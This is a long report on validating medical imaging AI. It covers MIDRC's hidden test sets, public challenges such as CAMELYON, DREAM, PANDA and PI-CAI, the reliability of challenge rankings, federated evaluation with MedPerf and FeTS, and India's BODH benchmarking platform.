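To test the method, Baughan and colleagues treated their 5,000 patients as one batch from a single hospital, so they didn't need to group by hospital. They split the same patients 2,000 times with different random numbers, then repeated this with a plain 80:20 draw that ignored the patients' traits. Both sides closely matched the original mix, with Black patients, for example, averaging 27.8% of the open side and 27.6% of the sequestered side. For most categories, the grouped method came significantly closer to an exact 80:20 split than the plain draw.

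Splitting the patients by group did no better than a plain random draw for the rarest groups, including the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients and the 15 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. The six traits have 9, 7, 4, 3, 3 and 4 categories, which makes 9,072 possible groups for 5,000 patients, so many patients from small minorities are alone in their group. A group of one can't be split 80:20, so the program sends that patient to the sequestered side with a probability of 20%, as a plain draw would. If all 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients were alone in their groups, the sequestered side would get three or four of them on average, but there would be a 12% chance that it got one or none.

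These accidents even out as batches accumulate, but the rarest groups will still have too few patients. At the rates in this sample, MIDRC would need about 420,000 patients in total before its sequestered side held 138 American Indian or Alaska Native patients with COVID-19, the number needed to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. It could reach that number sooner by sequestering half of the patients from the rarest groups instead of a fifth. Developers would have fewer of these patients to train on, but with so few available, they are probably more useful for testing whether the software fails for their group. Baughan and colleagues expect to depart from a perfect match between the two sides when a test requires it.

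### New patients from the same hospitals

Grouping by hospital means that each contributing hospital supplies both open and sequestered data. This makes the two sets comparable but limits what a test can show. A model trained on the open data is tested on new patients, but they come from the same hospitals, with the same scanners and X-ray technicians. The test is therefore internal validation, even though an outside body runs it and the developer has not seen the images.

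The share of patients who had COVID-19 surely differs between MIDRC's hospitals, so a model could raise its score by recognising the hospital, as in the Zech study. MIDRC's test set is external only for developers who trained on data from other hospitals.

Baughan and colleagues don't describe any hospital whose data MIDRC sequesters entirely. Their program records a code for each hospital, so MIDRC could at least report scores by hospital, which would reveal a model that did well on the pooled cases but badly within each site. It would be better to sequester all the data from some hospitals. MIDRC could do this now, because it announced on its website in June 2026 a grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative to add data from two sites as part of a global expansion. If it kept all of the first deliveries from those sites hidden, every developer's model would be tested on hospitals that the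 open data had never included.

### Testing on the sequestered data

In Kinahan's account, a developer finishes the software, defines its clinical task and intended patients, and sends MIDRC a request for a test. MIDRC advises on the test, draws a suitable sample from the sequestered cases and runs the software in a container inside an isolated computing system. It then reports to the developer and the FDA. Baughan and colleagues add that the report gives only summary results and that MIDRC never uses the whole sequestered set in one test.

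This follows much of the FDA's advice. The cases come at random from a growing database, and the firewall separates two organisations instead of two departments. MIDRC could also use a shared hidden set to compare two competitors' products, running both on the same cases without either company seeing the other's software. But Baughan and colleagues set no limit on how often a case can be used. Retiring old data will be awkward too, because hospitals remove the real dates before sending the images. MIDRC would have to estimate an image's age from the scanner and its settings.

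Only a small share of the cases also suit any given task. The 2023 competition was limited to adults with a portable chest X-ray taken close to a positive COVID-19 test, and 1,278 of the cases MIDRC had set aside for competitions qualified. If 2,000 sequestered cases matched a company's task and each test used 800 of them chosen at random, on average 40% of the cases in its second test would have been in its first.

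Many tests also need new labels. MIDRC had no severity grades for its X-rays, so 22 radiologists volunteered to provide them, with three grading each tuning or test case. Organisers then dropped 256 of the 1,267 graded cases to match the national mix of COVID-19 patients and to give the tuning and test sets a similar spread of severity, so about 770 readings went unused. If a company asked for a test on a new disease, someone would have to pay for the labelling, and each radiologist who did it would add to the number of people who had seen the hidden cases.

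It isn't clear how much developers use the service. Kinahan shows a result with an AUC of 0.82 but names no product, and the figure may be only an illustration. MIDRC's June 2026 website describes the non-public data as a resource for validation, competitions and regulatory approval, but lists no software that has been through the process. Baughan and colleagues said that a hidden set could speed up approval *if* regulators accepted it. Until MIDRC or the FDA publishes an example, the service is best regarded as well designed but without a public track record.

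As of 2026, users of the open data only have to register and accept a data use agreement. MIDRC is moving from COVID-19 to cancer and other chronic diseases, such as diabetes and heart disease. This should eventually make the sequestered set useful to many more companies.

MIDRC's funding and management are less settled. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government research funder, has supported it alongside NIBIB, and NIH's *2025 ODSS Funding for NIBIB* lists support for MIDRC's part in a pilot of a national AI research resource. Kinahan presents testing for developers as a way to sustain MIDRC, which presumably means charging for the tests. In May 2026, NIH asked which organisations could support MIDRC's operations, with replies due by 15 June (G2Xchange, *NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center*, 2026). This was market research and doesn't commit NIH to a contract.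 NIH is also setting up a separate Validation Center, with an application deadline of 2 October (ACR, 2026), to assess AI tools from PRIMED-AI, a new programme that combines images with other health data.

If another organisation takes over part of MIDRC's work, it will need the access log as much as the images. Without a record of which cases each developer's software has already been run on, the new operator could not tell whether a test was reusing them.

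## What have medical imaging challenges shown?

Long before MIDRC existed, researchers were testing medical AI on hidden cases in public competitions called challenges. Every team in an imaging challenge gets the same task, test cases and scoring rules, so challenges are the nearest precedent for a shared benchmark. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) traces the practice in medical imaging to a 2007 contest for software that outlines the liver. Before then, researchers often tested their methods on private data and chose their own metrics.

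Early challenges were small. A 2013 contest on counting dividing cells used images from 23 patients, according to *A Decade of GigaScience*. Later organisers gathered far more cases and compared the software with doctors.

### CAMELYON: cancer spread in lymph nodes

Breast cancer often spreads first to a lymph node in the armpit. Surgeons remove that node, and a pathologist searches thin stained slices of it for tumour cells. A cluster wider than 2 mm is a macrometastasis, and one between 0.2 and 2 mm is a micrometastasis.

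In the CAMELYON16 challenge, teams wrote software to find clusters of tumour cells in lymph node slides. *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) describes the 399 slides, one per patient, from Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen and University Medical Center Utrecht. Teams trained their software on 270 labelled slides, then ran it themselves on 129 unlabelled test slides and sent in the results, with a limit of three entries per team. Expert pathologists had checked the hidden test labels. For slides that were difficult or looked free of tumour, they used an extra stain that makes tumour cells stand out.

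The best of the 32 algorithms had an AUC of 0.994. Eleven Dutch pathologists who read the same slides averaged 0.810, and the best of them reached 0.884. But they had about two hours for all 129 slides, or less than a minute each. Another pathologist with no time limit took about 30 hours and reached 0.966, which is statistically hard to distinguish from the winning algorithm's score.

Most of the panel's errors were on small tumours. The 11 pathologists caught 93% of the slides with macrometastases but only 38% of those with nothing larger than a micrometastasis. The organisers deliberately included more of these slides than a hospital would see, which made the panel look worse. Dutch laboratories also have to apply the extra stain to any node that looks clear, so many of the missed tumours would get a second look. The study is good evidence that software can find small clusters that a hurried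 pathologist misses on a single slide, but much weaker evidence that it can outperform a pathology department.

CAMELYON17 added 1,000 slides from five Dutch centres, which used three types of scanner. The software had to work out how far the cancer had spread in each patient, so the organisers grouped the slides into 200 artificial patients with five slides each. They used half of the patients for testing and again released the test images without labels. All five centres supplied both training and test slides, so this contest was not an external validation either. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, a model trained on CAMELYON data had an AUC of 0.969 but did worse on slides from a new hospital and needed retraining.

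### The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge

The institutions that supplied mammograms for the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, held in 2016 and 2017, did not let participants view or download even the training images (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*). Teams instead submitted software containers, and the organisers' system trained and tested the models behind a firewall, on cloud computers donated by IBM and Amazon.

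The main data came from Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system, and covered 144,231 screening examinations of 85,580 women, of whom 952 were diagnosed with cancer within a year. The organisers used half of the data for training, 20% for a public ranking and 30% for the final test. They scored at most nine entries per team for the public ranking. They used a second collection, 166,578 examinations from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, only as an outside test.

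More than 1,100 people took part, and 31 teams reached the final test. The median AUC was 0.611 and the best was 0.858. Schaffter and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it caught the same share of cancers as the radiologists who had originally read the mammograms, then compared the models' specificity with the radiologists'. They also combined the eight best models into one, with and without the radiologist's decision as an input.

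| | United States (sensitivity 85.9%) | Sweden, first reader (sensitivity 77.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 66.3% | 88.0% |
| Eight models combined | 76.1% | 92.5% |
| Radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Eight models and the radiologist | 92.0% | 98.5% |

In the US data, the best single model would have recalled 337 of every 1,000 healthy women for further tests, compared with 95 for the radiologists. The models helped only when their output was combined with the radiologist's decision in a calculation made afterwards. No radiologist saw that output, so the study did not test how well radiologists would use it. In Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram and agree on a decision. Adding the models to that joint decision brought no improvement (98.1% specificity with the models, 98.5% without).

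The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the software. A woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within a year, and doctors mostly biopsy women whom a radiologist has recalled. If a model flagged a tumour that the radiologist missed and that was found two years later, the flag counted as a false alarm. This could explain a small part of the gap, but surely not all 242 extra recalls per 1,000 women.

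The winning model's AUC was higher in Sweden (0.903) than in the United States, and the 20 best models ranked in almost the same order in both countries (correlation 0.98). Schaffter and colleagues suggest that Swedish cancers were easier to detect because women there are screened less often. A model's score can therefore rise at a new hospital because the cases are easier, as Yu and colleagues warned in their review of external tests.

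Hiding the training images had a drawback, because teams couldn't look at them and the labels didn't show where in the breast the cancer was. Teams with access to other mammograms with the tumours marked did significantly better, so the ranking partly reflected who had good data of their own. A later brain tumour challenge left the data in the hospitals and sent the models there, an approach the next section covers.

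### PANDA: grading prostate biopsies

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the patterns its cells form in a biopsy, and they often disagree. In the PANDA challenge of 2020, software had to give each biopsy a grade from 1 to 5, or report no cancer. The contest attracted 1,010 teams from 65 countries (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*).

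Teams trained their software on 10,616 public biopsies from Radboud in the Netherlands and the Karolinska Institute, then uploaded it to Kaggle. Kaggle scored it on 393 tuning biopsies and on 545 test biopsies from the same two centres, but did not tell the teams their test scores. The teams submitted 34,262 versions in three months.

Unlike most challenge organisers, the PANDA organisers kept testing after the competition. They selected 15 algorithms, re-ran them on two other computer systems to confirm the Kaggle results, and tested them on biopsies that the teams knew nothing about. Of these biopsies, 741 came from two laboratories and a teaching hospital in the United States, and 330 from Karolinska University Hospital. The laboratories that prepared and scanned them had not handled the development data.

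The main measure was the quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of grades) / (average squared difference if the same grades were paired at random)

Suppose the software and the experts differ by one grade on 30% of biopsies and agree on the rest. The average squared difference is then 0.3. If pairing their grades at random would give 4.3, κ is 1 − 0.3/4.3, or about 0.93. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the table, κ is the average across the 15 algorithms, while sensitivity and specificity are for one typical algorithm and measure only whether it detected cancer.

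| | Same centres as training | United States | Karolinska University Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.931 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Sensitivity | 99.7% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Specificity | 92.9% | 75.2% | 84.3% |

Sensitivity barely changed on outside data, but false alarms among the cancer-free US biopsies rose from about 7% to 25%. Bulten and colleagues think this was partly because the teams could set their thresholds only on the European tuning biopsies. A hospital could correct for this by adjusting the threshold on a sample of its own biopsies, much as Lotfinia and colleagues suggested for differences between racial groups.

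The result from Karolinska University Hospital is not fully independent, because the one pathologist who graded all 330 biopsies had also graded the Swedish training data. Software could therefore score well partly by learning this pathologist's habits. But Bulten and colleagues found that the pathologist agreed closely with other experts, so the effect is probably small.

On 70 Dutch biopsies, the algorithms agreed with the expert panel better than 13 general pathologists from eight countries did (κ of 0.876 against 0.765). On 237 US biopsies, they did about as well as 20 US pathologists (0.828 against 0.820). The algorithms missed 1.9% of the cancers in the US biopsies and the pathologists missed 7.3%, but a typical algorithm correctly cleared 75% of the cancer-free biopsies, compared with 95% for a typical pathologist. A laboratory could use such software to decide which biopsies to read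 first, but if the software made the diagnosis at the same threshold, it would report cancer in a quarter of the cancer-free biopsies.

### PI-CAI: prostate cancer on MRI

The PI-CAI challenge dealt with an earlier step, deciding from an MRI scan whether a man has prostate cancer of grade 2 or higher. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bjartell and Huisman, 2024) describes an AI system that combined work by five teams. It was developed on 9,207 scans from three Dutch centres and tested on 1,000 hidden scans from four centres in the Netherlands and Norway. The reference standard came from tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up, so it didn't depend on a radiologist's reading of the scan.

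Sixty-two radiologists from 20 countries read 400 of the test scans for comparison. The software had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.86, according to The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI*. At the same sensitivity as the radiologists, the software raised about half as many false alarms.

Saha and colleagues also compared the software with the hospital radiologists' original readings for all 1,000 patients. Those radiologists had access to the patient's history and colleagues' advice. The software no longer had an advantage in this comparison, with a specificity of 68.9% against the hospitals' 69.0% at a sensitivity of 96.1%.

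Despite this near tie, the software did not meet the study's own standard for being no worse than the doctors. Saha and colleagues had decided in advance that the data must rule out a shortfall of more than 5 percentage points. Each specificity had a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −5.1 to +4.9 points, which just crosses the limit. An announcement on the challenge's website, *Primary Outcomes Published in The Lancet Oncology* (anindo, 2024), calls the software "comparable" to routine care, which is a fair description of the scores, though the study didn't prove it.

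There is little evidence on outside data. Norway was the only new country in the test, and more than 93% of the scans came from machines by one manufacturer, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2024). A 2025 review, *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, concludes that the results support using AI software to sort scans or as a second reader, but not to replace radiologists. AuntMinnie's *AI improves MRI diagnosis of prostate cancer* describes a later international study in which radiologists used the PI-CAI system as an aid, which is closer to how a hospital would use it.

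### 249 challenges, most with data from few places

Few challenges are as large or as careful as these. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 249 challenges (241 in their methods section) with 458 tasks, held between 2018 and 2023. Two people independently reviewed each challenge, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

The median task used data from one centre and two devices, so at least half of the tasks that reported the number of centres couldn't test whether software worked at a second hospital. The median test set had 102 cases. About 70% of tasks included data from the United States, 16% from China and 13% from Germany. Only 1% included data from Africa, which has about a sixth of the world's people.

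Much of the information a hospital would need was missing. Only 26% of tasks reported patients' ages, usually just as an average, and 30% reported the mix of men and women. The table shows other common gaps.

| Missing information | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How much the people labelling the cases disagreed | 74% |
| Which patients were eligible | 50% |
| Which scanners or other devices produced the images | 43% |
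| A description of the patients | 41% |
| Patients' diagnosis, treatment or other clinical details | 40% |

Some organisers may have known these details without publishing them. Reinke and colleagues used only public documents, so their figures measure what outsiders can find out.

The datasets were less accessible than they appeared. Organisers had made 81% of them public, but 38% required registration and 20% the organisers' approval. Only 41% of tasks had an unambiguous licence. Of the 398 tasks whose licensing Reinke and colleagues could classify, 20% had different licences listed in different places and 16% had no licence they could find. A company might therefore be unable to tell whether it was allowed to test a product on these data.

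Organisers have become much better at protecting test data. Until 2021, more than 70% of tasks each year let teams run their own software and send in the results, as CAMELYON did. By 2023, 75% of tasks required teams to submit the algorithm or its code. However, stricter submission rules do not make the images more representative.

### Why first place can be luck

Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed 150 challenges in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018). They found that an algorithm's rank often depended on the test cases, how the organisers turned scores into a ranking, and who supplied the reference answers.

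CAMELYON16 shows that a challenge's ranking can depend on a few cases. Its 49 slides with tumours and 80 without make 3,920 pairs, and the AUC is the share of these pairs in which a model scores the tumour slide higher. Scoring one tumour slide below every healthy slide would get 80 pairs wrong and lower a model's AUC by 0.020, which is more than the winner's 0.018 lead over the second-placed algorithm.

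The choice of ranking rule can also change which program wins. In this invented example, two programs outline a tumour on five scans, and the organisers use the Dice score to measure how much each outline overlaps with an expert's.

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Scan 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Program B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

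Program B has the better average score, but Program A is better on four scans out of five, so ranking them either way is defensible. A hospital where someone checks every outline might prefer A, because its failure on the fifth scan would be obvious, while one that uses the outlines unchecked would be safer with B.

Changing the labels can also change how the models rank. In *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*, Ling, Lei and colleagues (2025) had pathologists recheck all 1,399 CAMELYON slides. They removed 49, more than half because earlier cancer treatment had altered the tissue, and corrected labels on others. The original organisers had corrected only three labels, after looking at slides where the best algorithms disagreed with the reference standard.

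Ling and colleagues then retrained and retested 12 methods on the CAMELYON17 slides before and after the clean-up. With one of the image-analysis networks they used, the methods ranked first and fourth by F1 score swapped places. Both methods' scores varied by about 3 points between repeated runs, as much as the gap between them, so some of this change in ranking was probably due to chance. Another method, CLAM-MB, stayed at or near the top throughout.

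Rankings are more reliable when models differ widely. In the DREAM challenge, the order of the top 20 was almost the same in two countries because some models were far better than others. Leading models with similar scores are harder to rank. Reinke and colleagues found that the median test set for outlining tasks had 72 cases. If one model beats another by an average of 0.01 Dice on a test set of that size, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.06 across cases, the 95% margin of error on the lead is 1.96 × 0.06 / √72, or about 0.014. The second model could therefore be the better one.

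Ordinary research papers have the same problem. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* uses published scores and estimates of how often models agree on the same cases to calculate the probability that a claimed improvement is due to chance. More than 80% of the papers that introduced a new method claimed that it outperformed existing methods. The probability that the claim was false exceeded 5% in 86% of the papers on classification and 53% of those on outlining. Claims above 5% may still be true, but the papers haven't met the usual standard of proof.

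Organisers would do better to publish groups of models whose scores are too close to rank reliably than to name a single winner. The PANDA organisers came close to this by reporting the results of 15 algorithms together. Hospitals would lose little, since they can choose between models with nearly equal scores on other grounds, such as price and how well the software fits their computer systems.

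### What has come out of challenges

The best-known result is probably nnU-Net, a program that sets up a neural network to outline organs or tumours in a new dataset without expert tuning. It emerged from challenges, and the winning entry in M&Ms, the heart MRI challenge, was built on it. Researchers now have a strong standard method to test new ideas against.

Challenges have also led to a product that hospitals can buy. The French company Therapixel won the DREAM challenge and developed its entry into MammoScreen, which the FDA has cleared for sale. The winning model still raised more than three times as many false alarms as US radiologists, so it needed much more work after the contest. Reinke and colleagues cite MammoScreen as an example of how a good score can point towards clinical use, but note that a product also needs external validation, regulatory approval and a place in doctors'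 routines.

Public data can speed up development. In the PANDA challenge, the first team to reach a κ above 0.90 on the hidden test did so within ten days, using biopsies that few teams could have collected themselves. Ling and colleagues describe CAMELYON as one of the most widely used open datasets in computational pathology.

None of the four challenges tested whether patients did better. All of them used stored images, and their organisers ask for trials or further clinical testing before anyone relies on the software. The tasks chosen are also a poor guide to medical need. MRI was the most common type of image in the survey, at 35% of tasks, and 30% of tasks concerned the brain. Ultrasound was rare, although older adults in the United States had more than three times as many ultrasound scans as MRI scans in 2016, according to figures that Reinke and colleagues cite. Outlining was the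 most common task, at 39%, although doctors seldom outline organs by hand in routine care. Reinke and colleagues suspect that organisers choose tasks partly according to which data and labels they can get.

Some organisers have since made their tests more like hospital work. The 2025 MIDOG challenge, for example, added randomly chosen areas of each slide.

### After the competition ends

Most challenges are one-off projects. In the survey, 71% were new and only 6% had reached a fifth edition. Prize money is a minor cost, with a median of about €1,800 where organisers disclosed it. Labelling is expensive, and so is computing when organisers have to run every team's software themselves. DREAM relied on donated computing, while PI-CAI had sponsorship from Amazon's cloud business and grants from the European Commission and a Dutch health fund. Money for upkeep is harder to find, as it is for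 other shared datasets.

Only 31% of the surveyed challenges still accepted entries after the official end. For the others, a developer with a new model cannot get a comparable score, even if the hidden cases still exist. Of the tasks whose licensing Reinke and colleagues could classify, 8% had a licence for data that were no longer available, sometimes because the platform had shut down.

The CAMELYON16 organisers published their test labels after the contest. Anyone can now check the original results, but developers can also train on the test slides, so a high score on them is now weak evidence that a model works on new slides. The CAMELYON17 organisers kept the labels secret but made the images public, which carries the risk, described earlier, that others will label the images themselves. Ling and colleagues had their pathologists label the test slides from scratch and released the new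 labels in 2025.

PI-CAI's organisers found a better compromise. They released 1,500 of the training scans and offered a way to access the rest, but kept the 1,100 tuning and test scans hidden. Other researchers can still submit software to be scored on the hidden scans. This keeps the contest useful as a benchmark, as long as someone continues to pay for the platform and limits how often each team can test. The scans date from 2012 to 2021, so the organisers will also need money for new ones if the scores are to apply to the scanners that hospitals buy in future.

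## Must the data be gathered in one place?

PI-CAI's organisers can still score new software because they hold the hidden scans. Many hospitals are unwilling or legally unable to send scans to a central store. Federated evaluation removes the need for one by sending the model to each hospital and collecting only the scores.

A single breach of a central store can expose patients from every hospital that contributed. With federated evaluation, each hospital holds only the records it already had, and the main new risk comes from running somebody else's software on them.

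However, federated evaluation doesn't save the hospital much work. *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) lists seven steps in sharing data: finding the cases, converting them to a standard format, removing identifying details, labelling, legal and ethical review, licensing, and the transfer itself. Federated evaluation removes the transfer and makes the legal steps easier, but the hospital still has to find, convert and label its cases.

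### How MedPerf runs a test

MedPerf is open-source software for federated evaluation, developed through the non-profit MLCommons. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe how a test runs:

1. **A committee defines the benchmark.** Its members may be clinicians, patient representatives, regulators or challenge organisers. They choose the clinical problem, the eligible patients, the labelling method and the metrics. They also submit three containers: one prepares data, one holds an example model and one calculates scores. MedPerf's administrator has to approve the benchmark.
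2. **Each hospital prepares its cases.** Staff select and label the cases by the committee's rules. The first container converts the files to a common format, checks them for damage and calculates summary statistics. If the hospital agrees, the statistics go to MedPerf's server. The committee then decides whether to admit the dataset.
3. **Developers package their models.** Each developer puts a model in a container and uploads it to an online registry. After a trial run, the committee decides whether to accept the model.
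4. **The hospital runs the model.** MedPerf's program downloads the container and verifies it, and the hospital's staff approve it. The model then produces an answer for each case, and the scoring container compares the answers with the labels.
5. **The hospital approves the scores.** Staff review the results file and decide whether to upload it. No patient data go to the server.
6. **The platform combines and releases the scores** under a policy that the committee has set.

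The hospital's veto in step 5 makes taking part safer, but it could bias the results. A hospital where every model does badly might withhold its scores. The committee's policy may also let developers decide whether to share their results, and good results would be more likely to be shared. Committees would do better to require developers to publish their results, and to report how many hospitals ran the models but withheld the scores.

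MedPerf protects the hospital's data better than the developer's model. The hospital receives a copy of the model, and someone with a copy can sometimes reconstruct parts of its training data. Karargyris and colleagues leave that problem to developers for now. Models that companies offer only over the internet pose a harder problem, because the container would hold a program that sends each case to the company's service, and patient data would leave the hospital. This also conflicts with a safeguard in the 2021 paper that blocks network access for new code.

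### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

MedPerf's main use so far has been the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which software outlined brain tumours on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models on 2,625 test cases from 32 institutions on six continents. Eight of the institutions were already in the test set of BraTS 2021, an earlier contest that gathered its data in one place. The other 24 had supplied no training cases. The BraTS test set had 570 cases, so leaving data in the hospitals made the FeTS test set more than four times as large.

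The best model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most institutions, compared with about 0.83 between two experts outlining the same tumour. However, the hospitals in the federation had drawn their reference outlines by correcting the output of models trained on BraTS data. The contestants had trained their models on BraTS data too, which may explain some of the agreement between those models and the reference outlines.

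The leading models had similar scores at any one institution, but scores varied much more between institutions. The best model failed on some cases even at institutions that had supplied training cases. Zenk and colleagues could study the failures only in scans that the organisers held centrally. In some of these scans, the model had mistaken signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, or missed small spots of tumour away from the main one. The other test cases came with few details about patients or scanners, so the team could not explain why some hospitals had lower scores.

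Five of the 41 models were new entries, and only one of those teams had tried to adapt its model to differences between hospitals. The other 36 models came from BraTS 2021, and six of them ranked above every new entry. This suggests that training on a large, varied central dataset provides most of the achievable performance.

The practical problems were mostly about computers:

- Setting up the software took several weeks, even though the organisers had tried it at a few sites first. They fixed faults remotely, using log files, emails and video calls.
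- Some hospitals' IT departments didn't allow Docker, the usual container software, so the organisers converted the entries to another format.
- Several of the converted BraTS models did not work with some hospitals' graphics cards. Five institutions ran only some of the models, and the ranking left out four institutions. Official entries, for which the organisers had recommended a standard base container, ran everywhere.

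Computing time was manageable. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics card, or about 75 seconds per model for each patient. The missing results are more worrying, because hospitals with unusual computers may also have unusual scanners or patients. Leaving those hospitals out could make the models look more reliable than they are.

Zenk and colleagues warn that changes in staff, hardware or software at the hospitals will make a benchmark run across hospitals hard to maintain. A July 2026 review, *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, lists 570 test cases for the 2024 edition of FeTS. The central BraTS test set is the same size, so the organisers probably did not repeat the test across hospitals that year.

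### Three hospitals, three summaries

FeTS ranked the models at each institution and then averaged the ranks, so a small hospital counted as much as a large one. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. One model looks for a disease at three hospitals:

| | Patients with the disease | Found by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 736 | 92% |
| Hospital B | 150 | 126 | 84% |
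| Hospital C | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All patients pooled | 1,000 | 892 | 89.2% |
| Average of the three hospitals | | | 78.7% |

The pooled figure is the share of all these patients whom the model catches, and it mostly reflects results at Hospital A. The average is closer to what a hospital chosen at random from the three could expect. For a buyer whose patients and scanners resemble Hospital C's, the 60% is the relevant figure.

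The pooled sensitivity is also more precise than the average of the hospitals' sensitivities, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points compared with about 5. The average is less precise because a third of it comes from Hospital C, whose 50 patients give a margin of error of about 14 points.

When many hospitals test a model, the lowest score is partly due to chance. If a model has a true sensitivity of 85% at each of 32 hospitals, and each hospital tests it on 50 patients with the disease, the lowest score will be about 74% on average. The benchmark's owner should therefore have the hospitals with the lowest scores retest the model on new cases before anyone concludes that it fails there.

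Hospitals can pool sensitivity by sharing only counts, without revealing any patient's result. A pooled AUC needs the model's score for every patient, but going without it is a small loss, given how misleading it was in the Zech study. A bigger inconvenience is having to ask every hospital to run the analysis again if a committee later wants a new metric or subgroup.

### Checking labels and keeping secrets

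After the FeTS challenge, 16 institutions could share the reference outlines for 1,201 patients with the organisers. One organiser looked through them and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or very ragged, some scans were duplicates, and in 43 cases the annotators had marked blood as tumour. Removing the faulty cases did not change the results significantly, possibly because the training data contained similar mistakes. More than half of the test cases were at institutions that this check did not cover.

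The strongest argument for a central store is that one team can label every case by the same standard, and experts can recheck any case that all the models get wrong. In a federated test, the organisers may see only a low score from one hospital, which could mean that the model failed or that the labels were bad.

Hospitals can do some of the checking themselves. Zenk and colleagues compared the reference outlines with those of the BraTS 2021 winner and found that the fifth of cases with the least agreement, about 240 of 1,201, contained 68 of the 125 major errors (54.4%). A person should recheck these cases and correct the labels, because deleting the cases on which a leading model disagrees would raise the scores of similar models.

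Federated evaluation also makes each hospital responsible for keeping its own test cases secret. Under MedPerf's design, hospitals register a digital fingerprint of their data, which changes if anyone alters the files. The committee can therefore tell if a test set has changed, but not if researchers at the hospital have trained a model on it. A central store such as MIDRC needs one access log, while FeTS would have needed 32.

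If each of 32 hospitals has a 2% chance per year of leaking its test cases, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. Such a leak would spoil only one hospital's cases, though, and a model that did far better at that hospital than elsewhere would attract suspicion. A leak from a central store is less likely if its staff are careful, but it could spoil the whole test.

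The two approaches work well together. Zenk and colleagues suggest starting with a challenge on a smaller central dataset and then testing at many hospitals. If only the best ten of FeTS's 41 models had gone on to the hospitals, the computing time per 100 patients would have fallen from 86 hours to about 21. Experts could also use the central images to study the models' mistakes. A central store alone is probably enough when the images are low-risk and the hospitals the test needs to include are willing to share. Otherwise the test would miss the hospitals that can't share.

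### India's BODH platform

India's Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI (BODH) is an attempt to do this kind of testing on a national scale. The health minister launched it in February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur developed it with the National Health Authority, the government agency behind the country's digital health network. Under a 2024 agreement, IIT Kanpur was to build the platform and later transfer it to the Authority, according to Ang, in *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI*.

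Some of it exists. In January 2026, the partners used the underlying platform to hold a contest with three tasks: estimating bone age, detecting cataracts and detecting diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes). IIT Kanpur (2026) reports that 374 individuals and teams registered, and that the organisers scored the models on "Golden Datasets" through a federated system. By then the Authority had the platform running, and the Indian Council of Medical Research was piloting it. The announcement does not give the size of the datasets, the hospitals they came from or the models' scores.

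The larger claims about BODH are still plans. The Tribune reported at the launch that BODH would test AI systems for accuracy, robustness and bias before large-scale use. The government's Press Information Bureau, in *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026), describes a mechanism for testing tools before deployment but names no dataset, participating hospital or tested product. Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in May the Authority still described the benchmarking project as under development.

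The official accounts also differ on how BODH works. According to Rediff, data stay at their source and move only with the patient's consent, but the launch statement in Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* mentions "central private test sets". Both could be true if BODH combines a hidden central set with hospital data, but the statement doesn't explain this. The Press Information Bureau's July backgrounder, *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026), describes training rather than testing. Developers train models where the data are and take away only the weights, the numbers a model has learned, "to ensure total privacy". That promise is too strong, because weights can reveal far more about patients than test scores do. If developers can both train and test on BODH, it will also need a fixed split between training patients and test patients.

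By July 2026, the national network that BODH would draw on linked more than 1.04 billion health records to over 930 million personal accounts. The records stay with the hospital, laboratory or insurer that created them. Before these records can serve as test cases, someone has to obtain consent, find the patients who suit the task and establish the correct answer for each one, as the FeTS hospitals had to do.

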